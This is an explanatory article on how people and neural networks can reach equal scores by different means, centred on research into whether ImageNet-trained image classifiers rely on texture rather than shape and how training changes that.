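# When people and neural networks perform a task equally well by different means

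## What does it mean to perform equally well by different means?

Two systems perform a task equally well by different means when their results match but their procedures differ. The idea comes up most often in comparisons of people and artificial neural networks, the kind of computer program behind present-day image recognition and language models. Networks have matched or passed human scores on a growing list of tests since about 2015. Whether they work in anything like the human way is a separate question, which psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists have studied mostly in vision, where it is easy to show a person and a network exactly the same pictures.

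### Neural networks and the human score on ImageNet

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections, each of which has a number called its weight. *Questioning Foundations*, a chapter of the textbook *What Is Cognitive Psychology?*, likens the units to neurons. Each unit adds up the signals it receives through its weighted connections and turns the total into its own activity level. Input units represent the stimulus (for a picture, the colour of every pixel), output units represent the response, and the knowledge needed to get from stimulus to response is spread across all the weights. To set the weights, a training program gives the network an example, compares the output with the correct label, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with further examples, often many millions of times. The label specifies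 the correct answer but not how the network should reach it.

Much of the research on vision concerns convolutional networks, or CNNs. A CNN passes the same small filters, a few pixels wide, over the whole picture, then applies further filters to the results, layer after layer. For years, the standard dataset for training and testing CNNs was ImageNet, which has 1.2 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes, from red foxes to water bottles. In the yearly contest built on ImageNet, a network's answer counted as wrong only if the right class was missing from its five best guesses. By this measure, the winning error rate fell from 16.4% in 2012 to 6.7% in 2014, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) then reported 4.94%, the first published result below the human error rate of 5.1%.

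The human error rate came from one annotator, who labelled 1,500 test images after practising on others from the collection, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. Most human mistakes came from fine distinctions, in a list with 120 kinds of dog, or from not realising that a class was on the list. The network still failed on some images that any person would find trivial. According to *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, the result does not mean that machine vision is better than human vision in general. The best models have since exceeded 95% accuracy on newer, corrected sets of ImageNet labels, according to Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024) in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*. With scores this close to 100%, average accuracy can show little difference between a network and a person.

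### Decision rule and strategy

A decision rule is a system's mapping from inputs to answers, whatever happens inside the system. A strategy, or mechanism, is the procedure it uses to reach those answers. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) illustrates the difference with two sorting programs, Quicksort and Mergesort.

Suppose both programs receive the list 5, 2, 8, 1. Quicksort picks one number, say the 5, puts the smaller numbers (2 and 1) on its left and the larger one (8) on its right, and repeats this on each side until nothing is left to split. Mergesort splits the list into 5, 2 and 8, 1, and keeps splitting until every piece is a single number. It then joins the pieces in order, first into 2, 5 and 1, 8, and then into the full list, each time taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. Both programs return 1, 2, 5, 8, and they would agree on any other list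 of numbers. They share a decision rule but use different strategies. Nobody could tell them apart from the sorted lists, but timing them might help, because a Quicksort that always picks the first number slows down badly on a long list that is already in order, while Mergesort does not.

Well before current neural networks, the philosopher and psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure, built from the same basic operations. *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition*, another chapter of the same textbook, uses the example of ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist by fitting the user's sentences into templates and turning them into replies. Weizenbaum did not try to make it understand language, yet some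 users were hard to convince that they were not talking to a person. But ELIZA matched a human therapist only in certain conversations with certain people, a much narrower match than the one between Quicksort and Mergesort, so "the same outputs for the same inputs" can mean several things.

### Three grades of equality

The loosest kind of equality is the same average score. At the error rates of 2015, the human annotator would get about 77 of 1,500 photographs wrong and the network about 74. Those rates would be the same whether the two got nearly the same photographs wrong or had no mistakes in common.

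A stricter standard requires two systems to give the same answer on every item tested, including the same mistakes. Systems that meet this standard may still give different answers on items outside the test.

Strictest of all is the same answer on every possible input, which amounts to having the same decision rule. For a very small system one can prove this. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, build a network by hand that computes the absolute value of a number, that is, the number without its minus sign:

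|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

If x is positive, the first term gives x and the second gives 0; if x is negative, it is the other way round. The network is therefore right for every number. A network that learns the same function from examples between −1 and 1 can match the hand-built one closely within that interval, so both would pass a test confined to it, but most such networks fail to continue the pattern outside it.

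Nobody can check every possible image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, the number of possible colour images has more than 362,000 digits. Any claim that a person and an image classifier share a decision rule is therefore an extrapolation from a small sample.

Even the strictest grade of equal performance doesn't show that two systems use the same strategy, as the sorting programs illustrate. It is safer to infer different strategies from different errors. Geirhos and colleagues treat similar errors as a necessary but not sufficient condition for similar strategies, since systems that work in the same way should get the same items wrong. But the differences must be systematic to count for much, because a lapse of attention can make two people disagree about a picture even if they see in the same way.

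### Outlines and fur

A small example with 100 photographs, 50 of cats and 50 of elephants, illustrates the grades. Every cat has a cat's outline and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's outline and skin. One rule uses only the outline, and another uses only the surface.

| Outline | Surface | Photographs in the test | Outline rule answers | Surface rule answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat fur | 50 | Cat | Cat |
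| Elephant | Elephant skin | 50 | Elephant | Elephant |
| Cat | Elephant skin | 0 | Cat | Elephant |
| Elephant | Cat fur | 0 | Elephant | Cat |

Both rules score 100% and agree on every photograph, but they are different decision rules because they give different answers for a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Testing them on ten thousand more photographs of ordinary cats and elephants would not reveal this difference, since every photograph would fall into the top two rows.

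In a slightly messier version of the test, two of the photographs have outlines too blurred to read, and the outline rule guesses wrong on both. Two others show hairless cats, and the surface rule gets those wrong. Each rule now scores 98%, yet they disagree on four photographs. Their average scores don't reveal this difference, but comparing their individual answers would. In the clean version, even that comparison would not show that the rules differ.

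The usual test of a network resembles the clean version. Researchers split a collection of examples at random, train the network on one part and test it on the other. The test examples are new to the network, but they come from the same source and vary in the same ways. This is a same-distribution test ("i.i.d." in technical papers). If outline and surface always go together in the collection, they go together in both parts. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that no same-distribution test can then tell the rules apart. An out-of-distribution test, such as the cat in elephant skin, uses examples that differ systematically from the training examples.

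*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) includes such a picture, made by computer from a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, gave the plain photograph a 71.1% probability of being a tabby cat. Its top answer for the mixed picture was Indian elephant, at 63.9%, whereas people still see a cat. Neither answer is strictly a mistake, because a cat made of elephant skin has no correct label. One picture is also little evidence of how the network treats others, but it is enough to show that ResNet-50 and people do not use the same decision rule, however close their scores on ordinary photographs.

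### When the answers agree and the insides do not

A pair of small picture-drawing networks suggests that strategy can still matter when two systems agree on everything. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examined a network that takes the position of a point and returns a colour for it. Run over a whole grid of points, it draws a skull, and that image is a complete record of what the network does. The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing, from 15 on the screen, the ones they liked as parents of the next generation. Kumar and colleagues then started a second network of the same architecture from random weights and trained it in the conventional way to return the same colour as the first at every point.

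The two skulls look identical. The bred network establishes left-right symmetry in its early layers and keeps it, so both halves of the face depend largely on the same weights. The trained network is a patchwork through 12 layers, and the symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth while the image remains a skull, whereas changing one in the trained network produces meaningless distortions.

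The difference matters when training resumes. Lehman and Stanley trained both kinds of network further on only one region of the picture, such as the area around the mouth, moving the target in small steps to an open mouth and then back. Over 30 such cycles, the bred network kept the rest of the face intact, while the conventionally trained one gradually corrupted it. Both forgot badly when the new material, an X painted over one side of the skull, did not fit the bred network's internal organisation. These networks are tiny, and the well-organised ones came from human selection or hand design, so the result cannot indicate how common such hidden differences are in large models. It does show that networks with identical outputs may diverge after further training.

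### The convergence argument

The convergence argument against these examples is that systems that solve the same demanding task are likely to have found the same solution. An easy task has many solutions, so two systems can solve it in very different ways, but each added demand rules some solutions out. For example, if the cat test also includes mixed pictures labeled by their outline, the surface rule no longer scores 100%. In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turn an earlier, informal version of the argument by Cao and Yamins into theorems. The theorems show that if two networks solve a sufficiently hard task with almost no units to spare, and their last layers match up to a linear re-mixing of the units, then their earlier layers must match too, down to individual units. It is far from clear that brains or large networks are this economical, and the evidence on whether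 real systems converge is mixed.

### Carrying findings over from people to networks

Much of the psychology of human vision concerns how people see: which objects they find hard, which illusions fool them, and what they can still recognise when a picture changes. These findings are reasonable predictions about a network that shares the human strategy, but guesses about one that matches only the human score. We can assume that a person who names nearly all the animals in a set of photographs will also recognise a line drawing of a cat. The same assumption has to be tested for a network, because inferring an underlying ability from a test score (competence from performance) is based on experience with people.

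In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) looked for known phenomena of human and monkey vision, one by one, in VGG-16, a CNN trained on ImageNet. The network shared some of them. Like people, it treats left-right mirror images as more alike than upside-down ones. Putting an object against an unexpected background, such as a hatchet in a supermarket, lowered accuracy in both, by 13 or 14% in two studies of people and by 20 to 27% in the network, depending on how many guesses it was allowed. Other phenomena were missing from the network, including the ways people process three-dimensional shape and objects that partly hide one another.

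The Thatcher effect depended on the network's training. In this effect, a face whose eyes and mouth are upside down looks grotesque when the face is upright but quite normal when the whole picture is inverted. VGG-16 showed the effect in some intermediate layers but lost it by the last ones. In a network of similar architecture trained to recognise faces, the effect grew steadily from layer to layer and stayed strong to the end.

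## Do image classifiers go by texture where people go by shape?

Several kinds of experiment show that CNNs trained in the standard way on ImageNet do much worse than people when an object's texture is missing or misleading. Researchers dispute whether these networks also prefer texture to shape, as the cat in elephant skin suggests, because the measured preference depends heavily on the design of the test. One ResNet-50 went from a clear texture preference to a clear shape preference when two researchers whitened the background of the test pictures.

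### The cue-conflict experiment

Before 2018, a common view was that CNNs recognise objects by combining edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos and colleagues tested this against the possibility that local textures matter more. They used 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle, car and knife. People and four CNNs named almost all of them correctly, in colour and in greyscale. The researchers then removed the texture, either by turning each object into a black silhouette or by keeping only its edges as thin lines. The networks did much worse than people on the silhouettes, and the gap was even wider on the edge drawings.

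This result fits a preference for texture, but it has another explanation. The networks had been trained on photographs, with no line drawings, and CNNs tend to do badly on pictures that look very different from their training examples. A network might use shape to classify photographs and still fail on sketches. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted pictures that kept the general statistics of photographs but whose shape and texture matched different categories.

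They made these by style transfer, which combines the content of one picture with the style of another. A program adjusts the pixels of a new picture until the activity it produces in a trained CNN meets two conditions. The activity at each position has to resemble that for the object photograph, which preserves the outlines. The CNN's filters also have to respond together about as often as they do for the texture picture, regardless of where they respond, which reproduces the texture.

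The textures came from 48 pictures, three per category. For animals these were mostly close-ups of fur or skin. Man-made objects have no such surface, so the researchers used crowds of the same object, such as many bottles side by side. They replaced any source picture that one of the four networks got wrong, so a network that ignored the shape of a bear had recognised that bear in the original photograph. They made five pictures for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all (16 × 16 × 5). The analysis left out the 80 in which the two categories were the same.

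Ten people worked through the whole set in about 47 minutes. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the picture, then a screen of visual noise for 200 milliseconds. The main text gives 300 milliseconds for the picture, but the appendix gives 200, and only 200 fits the stated trial length of 2,200 milliseconds. The noise limits how much the brain can process the picture after a first pass, which makes the comparison fairer with networks whose signals run only from input to output. The participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons, one per category. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped the 1,000 ImageNet classes onto the same 16 categories.

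The score counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers ÷ (shape answers + texture answers)

Suppose a network gives the shape category for 150 of the 1,200 pictures, the texture category for 450 and some other category for the remaining 600. Its shape bias is 150 ÷ (150 + 450), or 25%, and the 600 other answers do not affect it.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Deeper, wider and more compact networks also favoured texture, as did a network trained on a different collection of photographs. People and networks alike gave neither the shape nor the texture answer for a substantial fraction of the pictures.

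Geirhos and colleagues also varied the instructions. Ten people told to go by shape answered almost exactly like the group given neutral instructions. Another ten, told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, still gave a substantial share of shape answers. In a different control, the researchers cut an object's silhouette out of a texture picture and placed it on a white background, so the texture stopped at the object's edge. People still favoured shape, but the networks' preference for texture was weaker, a difference that later critics took up.

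### Texture in the background

Style transfer spreads texture across the whole image. In the conflict pictures, the elephant skin covers both the cat and the background, while the cat's outline occupies only part of the frame. This gives texture an advantage, since a CNN's filters respond to it everywhere.

Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, measured the head start. They changed only the pictures, keeping the same scoring and an ordinary ImageNet-trained ResNet-50. The last column of the table is the product of their two figures and shows shape answers as a share of all pictures.

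| Test pictures | Shape bias | Pictures given a shape or texture answer | Pictures given the shape answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 65.8% | 14% |
| Background whitened | 66.3% | 66.3% | 44% |
| Whitened, object at half size | 87.7% | 57.1% | 50% |
| Whitened, object at quarter size | 89.1% | 42.7% | 38% |

The background need not be white, since a landscape behind the object gave a shape bias of 55.2%. Shrinking the object favors shape because an object at half the width and height has half the length of outline but only a quarter of the textured area. Wolff and Wolff attribute the weaker effect in the earlier cut-out silhouettes to the loss of lines inside the object, such as a cat's eyes and the edges of its legs. Filling a silhouette with a foreign texture removes all of these lines, whereas style transfer keeps many of them.

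Wolff and Wolff also looked for a preference in networks that had not been trained on photographs. They drew ten simple features (three shapes, three textures and four colours), paired them to form classes, and trained a smaller network, ResNet-18, on the pairs. In test pictures that combined features from different classes, the network mostly classified by whichever feature covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the order of preference reversed. A feature also had less influence if its appearance varied, if it resembled a feature of another class, or if it was missing from some training examples. After controlling for size and variability, they found no general preference for texture, shape or colour. However, these pictures were plain figures on a black background, and the cues in photographs are not so evenly matched.

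In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) reached a similar result with a method from child psychology. In the standard test, a child sees an object with an invented name and decides which of two others has the same name, one with the same shape or one with the same surface texture. The researchers showed networks similar triplets and compared the activity each image produced in the layer before the output. They counted a shape choice when the shape match produced activity closer to the original object's than the texture match did. With the full background texture, ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of cases. As the researchers faded the background to white, every network chose shape more often, though ResNet-50 reached only slightly above 50%. Vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and can relate any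 patch to any other, reached 70 to 80%.

Some of that shift is suspect, because an untrained ResNet-50 also showed a strong shape bias. In these triplets, the shape match covered exactly the same pixels as the original object, so Tartaglini and colleagues moved the objects to random positions. All the networks still chose shape more often than chance. The preference was weaker with unfamiliar shapes and textures, and some networks favoured texture when the objects were large. With these stimuli in random positions, the untrained ResNet-50 stayed near chance, while the trained one chose shape more often.

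The background can explain much of the networks' score, but not why they differed from people, who saw the same texture-filled pictures and answered with the shape. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may have trouble separating an object from its surroundings. If so, the original experiment found a real difference between people and CNNs, but the difference is as much about picking out the object as about preferring shape to texture.

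### Unreadable textures and picture buttons

The human figure of 95.9% is also hard to interpret, because some of it may reflect textures that people could not identify. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to name either the shape or the texture in pictures from the original set. Their agreement was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Someone who cannot make out the texture has little choice but to answer with the shape. Likewise, the group whom Geirhos and colleagues told to report the texture could have given shape answers because they could not identify the textures or because they had a deep habit of seeing shape.

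The shape and texture cues are also not fully separate. A "bottle texture" made of many bottles contains bottle outlines, so a network that follows it may be using small shapes. Kim and colleagues checked for this by comparing success rates category by category across many networks. Success with the shape cue in the conflict pictures correlated with success on edge drawings, but not on silhouettes, which show only the overall outline. Success with the texture cue also correlated with success on pictures of pure shape. Style transfer also doesn't keep the balance between the two cues constant. In one picture, elephant skin hides the shape of a keyboard.

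The 16 buttons showed small icons of the categories, mostly recognisable by their outlines. Tartaglini and colleagues point out that participants who noticed both cues, and had no instruction about which to report, could have taken the icons as a hint to report shape. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, and used written category names in their own experiment. That experiment had no cue conflicts, though, so the effect of the icons on the 95.9% remains unknown. It would have to be very large to bring people down to the level of ResNet-50.

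### What the ratio leaves out

Shape bias is a ratio, so it does not measure how well a system recognises either cue. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network that names the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2%. Its shape bias is 80%, the same as that of a network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20%, which is ten times as good at both. A rising score can therefore mean that a network has become better at recognising shape or worse at recognising texture.

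In Wolff and Wolff's results, the shape bias rose slightly between half size and quarter size, from 87.7% to 89.1%, even though the share of pictures for which ResNet-50 gave the shape answer fell from about 50% to 38%. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they stored networks' weights with less and less precision, from 32 bits per number down to 2. Accuracy on ImageNet fell, but the shape bias on the conflict pictures rose. That rise probably doesn't mean that rounding the weights made the networks more humanlike.

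They also object to translating ImageNet's 1,000 classes into 16 categories. If a network's best guess is "rabbit", which is not among the 16, and its next guess is "cat", the usual scoring records "cat". When answers were not restricted to the 16 categories, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in an average of 4% of the conflict pictures and the texture in 21%. With the restriction, the averages were 20% and 30%. The restriction makes these networks look more inclined to shape, so removing it would strengthen the original claim. Keeping it can also be justified, since people had only 16 buttons to choose from.

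Kim and colleagues built a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. It has 6,000 source images in 20 categories, ten that people recognise mainly by shape (clock, hourglass) and ten that they recognise mainly by texture (strawberry, brain coral). The test shows each cue in as pure a form as the researchers could make it. Human agreement was much higher than on the conflict pictures:

| Fleiss' kappa | Shape | Texture |
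|---|---|---|
| Original cue-conflict pictures | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The scoring uses the network's full ranking of possible labels. If the correct label comes first, the picture earns 1 point; if it comes second, 1/2; if it comes hundredth, 1/100. The average over the shape pictures is the network's shape sensitivity, and the average over the texture pictures is its texture sensitivity. Kim and colleagues report these separately and also compute a preference:

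texture preference = texture sensitivity ÷ (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

For an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 this was 0.49, almost even, compared with 0.77 on the original pictures. Under the new scoring, both sensitivities fell together in the coarsely stored networks, as expected from damaged networks.

REFINED-BIAS is a better test of whether a system can recognise each cue, but a less convincing test of which cue it prefers, because the cues no longer compete within a picture. The researchers also chose categories whose cues both people and networks could recognise, and this selection may account for some of the evenness. The 88 participants only had to recognise the cues, so there is no human preference score on the same scale as ResNet-50's 0.49, and we cannot tell from that figure whether the network resembles people.

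### Removing one cue at a time

When cues such as shape and texture conflict in an image, the one that determines the answer may not be the one that recognition normally depends on. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained.

They used 800 photographs in 16 categories. To disrupt the overall shape, they cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also broke up smaller parts, which they call local shape. They reduced the texture with a filter that smooths fine surface detail but largely spares strong edges, and removed the colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, again for 200 milliseconds and followed by noise. The figures show accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unaltered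 photographs.

| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet (a CNN) | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP (trained on images with captions) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

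The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when texture was smoothed but only 28% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no built-in texture bias and depend mainly on local shape. They suggest that the conflict experiment picked up the same dependence, because its textures contained small shapes. A separate check on all 1,000 ImageNet classes found the same order of dependence for 88% of them. Local shape mattered unusually little for some classes, including zebra, corn and stone wall. The order also changed with the type of picture. Networks trained on satellite and aerial images depended far more on texture, and those trained on medical images tended to depend on colour.

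The table does not support the simple idea that people go by overall shape, either. When the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid were scrambled, people lost less than 4% of their accuracy, while the standard ResNet-50 lost 17%. Even with 36 scrambled pieces, people could usually still name the object, and they seem able to use whatever cues are left.

Some of the gap comes from the scoring. A network was marked correct only if it gave the right category a probability above 50%, whereas a person only had to click on the right word. When Burgert and colleagues accepted each network's top answer instead, the standard ResNet-50 rose from 28% to 36% with local shape disrupted. ConvNeXtV2, a more recent CNN, rose from 65% to 75%, about level with people.

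A harder problem is that the alterations were not equally severe. Burgert and colleagues measured their effects at nearly the same settings and found that the smoothing filter left about half of the fine texture in place, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the edge structure. People also lost less from the smoothing (2%) than from the shuffle (24%). The standard ResNet-50 lost about ten times as much as people did from the smoothing and about three times as much from the shuffle. By ratio, then, it differs from people most on texture, though the gap in percentage points is wider for local shape. Ratios of such small losses are unreliable, so neither comparison is clearly the right one.

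Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the damage on a common scale. They described each picture by simple measurements of its patterns at several scales, without using a neural network, and calculated how far apart the categories lay compared with the spread inside each category. If J is the ratio of these two quantities, then

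damage = 1 − J(altered pictures) ÷ J(original pictures)

A value of 0 means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues then blurred the pictures to weaken the texture and warped them to weaken the shape, each at many strengths. They compared blur with warping wherever the damage was similar. All five CNNs kept less of their accuracy under blur than under warping. This suggests that they depend more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

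The equal scale may not fully explain the reversal, because Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping to avoid the artificial seams that shuffled pieces create. In a preliminary comparison, before they matched the amounts of damage, ResNet-50 already kept less accuracy under blur (64%) than under warping (72%). Their damage scale also depends on the measurements they chose to describe the pictures, and other measurements might rank the same alterations differently. They ran no recognition test with people. For now, whether CNNs seem to depend more on shape or on texture varies with how the pictures are damaged.

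### The same pieces in a different order

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests how well networks use shape without comparing it with their use of texture. The researchers used an image-generating model to make pairs of pictures, each pair built from the same 16 square pieces. In one pair, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. Because the pieces are the same, local texture cannot reveal which animal is which. A pair counts as correct only if the network names both pictures correctly. With nine categories, guessing would succeed on about one pair in 81. A network cannot raise its score by getting worse at using texture.

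ResNet-50 named both pictures in 16.7% of the pairs, far below people. Right up to the last layer, its activity was more similar for a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces than for two wolves made from different ones. Networks that can use only small patches of a picture scored between 1% and 6%, so the new edges where two pieces meet provide very little information on their own.

This agrees with the other experiments that tested people and networks on the same pictures. Texture is absent from silhouettes and edge drawings, misleading in the conflict pictures, weaker after smoothing and useless in the anagrams. Each time, people named the object from its shape much more reliably than a standard ResNet-50 did. That difference does not depend on the formula for shape bias, the background or the icons, although such choices do affect the direction and size of a network's preference.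 For example, ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22% on one set of pictures but can score 66% or 88% on altered versions of them.

The difference also shrinks in newer networks. CLIP was within about 3 percentage points of people in every column of Burgert and colleagues' table, and the best networks on the anagrams came close to the human score. Doshi and colleagues compared two vision transformers of the same size, one trained on ImageNet labels and the other, SigLIP, trained to match pictures with text. On ImageNet photographs their accuracy was almost equal, at 76.4% and 75.0%. On the anagrams, the network trained on labels scored 23.6% and SigLIP scored 77.8%.

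## Why do networks come to prefer texture, and does training for shape make them humanlike?

Small patches of a photograph are usually enough to identify what it shows, so standard ImageNet training does little to make a network learn the shape of a whole object. When researchers alter the training pictures to make small patches less useful, the same kinds of network classify objects by shape far more often, and some reach human levels of shape bias. Many of them are still much worse than people at recognising an object from how its parts are arranged.

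### Small patches are enough for ImageNet

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built CNNs called BagNets by replacing many of ResNet-50's 3 × 3 filters with filters that cover a single position. As a result, no unit receives information from a square larger than 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side, depending on the version, in a picture 224 pixels a side. A BagNet gives every square a score for each of the 1,000 classes, averages the scores over all the squares, and picks the class with the highest average.

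The average does not depend on where the squares are, so a picture of five unconnected wheels would give a BagNet more evidence for a bicycle than a photograph of a bicycle would. The name comes from "bag of words", a way of classifying documents by counting their words and ignoring the order.

BagNets nevertheless do well on ImageNet. When Geirhos and colleagues tested them, their five best guesses included the right class for 70.0% of photographs with 9-pixel patches, 80.3% with 17-pixel patches and 86.4% with 33-pixel patches, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Some of the most useful patches did not show the object. For example, BagNets often recognised the tench, a large fish that anglers hold up for the camera, by fingers in front of a greenish background.

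Allowing five guesses makes the patches look more informative than they are. With a single guess, the 33-pixel BagNet scored 61.3% in tests by Doshi and colleagues, compared with about 76% for ResNet-50.

An ordinary network might also use whole shapes even though patches would be enough, so Brendel and Bethge looked for signs of this in VGG-16. They scrambled photographs with a program that keeps the local patterns but not their positions. This made many of the pictures much harder for people to recognize, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also covered several separate parts of a picture, first one at a time and then all at once. In a BagNet, the effect of covering all the parts is the sum of the separate effects. VGG-16 came close to this when the parts were more than 30 pixels apart, so adding up patches describes it well. Deeper networks departed further from the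 sum, so the description fits them less well.

### Making texture useless

If a network can label most photographs correctly from local patterns, it makes few errors that could train it to use outlines. Geirhos and colleagues tested this explanation by making a version of ImageNet in which texture no longer predicted the label.

To make Stylized-ImageNet, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting drawn at random from a collection of 79,434. A lemur kept roughly the same outline, but brushwork that could have appeared on any other object replaced the texture of its fur. A ResNet-50 trained from scratch on these images had a shape bias of 81%, compared with 22% for the same architecture trained on the original photographs.

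The table gives their accuracy figures, in percent, with five guesses allowed.

| | Trained and tested on photographs | Trained on photographs, tested on stylized pictures | Trained and tested on stylized pictures | Trained on stylized pictures, tested on photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9 | 16.4 | 79.0 | 82.6 |
| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 86.4 | 4.2 | 48.9 | 53.0 |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 80.3 | 2.5 | 29.3 | 32.6 |
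| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 70.0 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 10.9 |

The third column of figures suggests that repainting removes most of the useful local information. ResNet-50 could still learn the task, while the BagNet with the smallest patches dropped from 70.0% to 10.0%. What ResNet-50 learned from stylized pictures also carried over well to photographs, but what it learned from photographs hardly carried over to stylized pictures.

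Since the architecture was the same in both cases, the preference for texture must have come largely from the training pictures. Architecture still sets limits, as the BagNets illustrate, but ResNet-50 can learn either preference. Training for shape doesn't have to reduce accuracy on photographs. ResNet-50 scored 76.1% with one guess after ordinary training and 60.2% after training on stylized pictures alone, but 76.7% after training on both kinds together and then on photographs again.

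The 81% figure may overstate the change, because style transfer produced both the training pictures and the cue-conflict pictures used to measure it. Geirhos and colleagues used a different program for each set, so the network could not simply have learned one program's quirks. But it still had a lot of practice at ignoring textures that a computer had laid over a photograph.

### Cropping, colour, blur and noise

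Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained networks to name either the large letter or the small one in pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. AlexNet and ResNet-50 learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet learned it with fewer examples and less training than the small one.

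They then looked at the standard method of preparing photographs for training, which cuts a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it to full size. Such a piece might show an ear and some fur but not the outline of the animal. Using a fixed crop from the centre instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet from 76.6% to 70.7%. It also raised the shape bias of three other CNNs.

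Finally, they altered some of the training pictures in ways that resemble the varied conditions in which people see things. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns show accuracy with one guess.

| Training of ResNet-50 | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
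| Standard | 19.5 | 11.7 | 48.4 | 76.6 | 22.4 |
| Colours distorted | 25.8 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 76.9 | 28.1 |
| Blur added | 30.7 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 76.8 | 29.0 |
| Noise added | 36.1 | 20.1 | 35.5 | 75.9 | 29.8 |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 48.7 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 73.5 | 30.9 |
| More of the pictures altered | 55.2 | 33.3 | 27.1 | 72.0 | 30.4 |
| Three times as much training | 62.2 | 38.3 | 23.3 | 71.1 | 30.5 |

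Shape answers more than tripled, so a weaker ability to recognise texture does not fully explain the rise in shape bias. However, the last two steps added more than 13 points of shape bias without improving the network's recognition of sketches, which have no texture to rely on.

Hermann and colleagues conclude that people and CNNs may differ here more because of what they have seen than because of how they work inside. They could also extract more shape information from the later layers of an ImageNet-trained CNN than its answers reflected, so the network does not discard shape altogether. In the cue-removal experiment by Burgert and colleagues, a modern training recipe more than doubled the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when local shape was disrupted, which fits this account.

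### Larger training sets and language

Later systems have a higher shape bias even when nobody set out to increase it. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier studies found more shape bias in vision transformers than in CNNs, and still more in transformers trained on larger datasets. A large version of CLIP has a shape bias of about 60%. The only systems Gavrikov and colleagues knew of with a human level of shape bias were classifiers made from image generators. These classifiers try each possible label and keep the one that best helps the generator reconstruct the picture.

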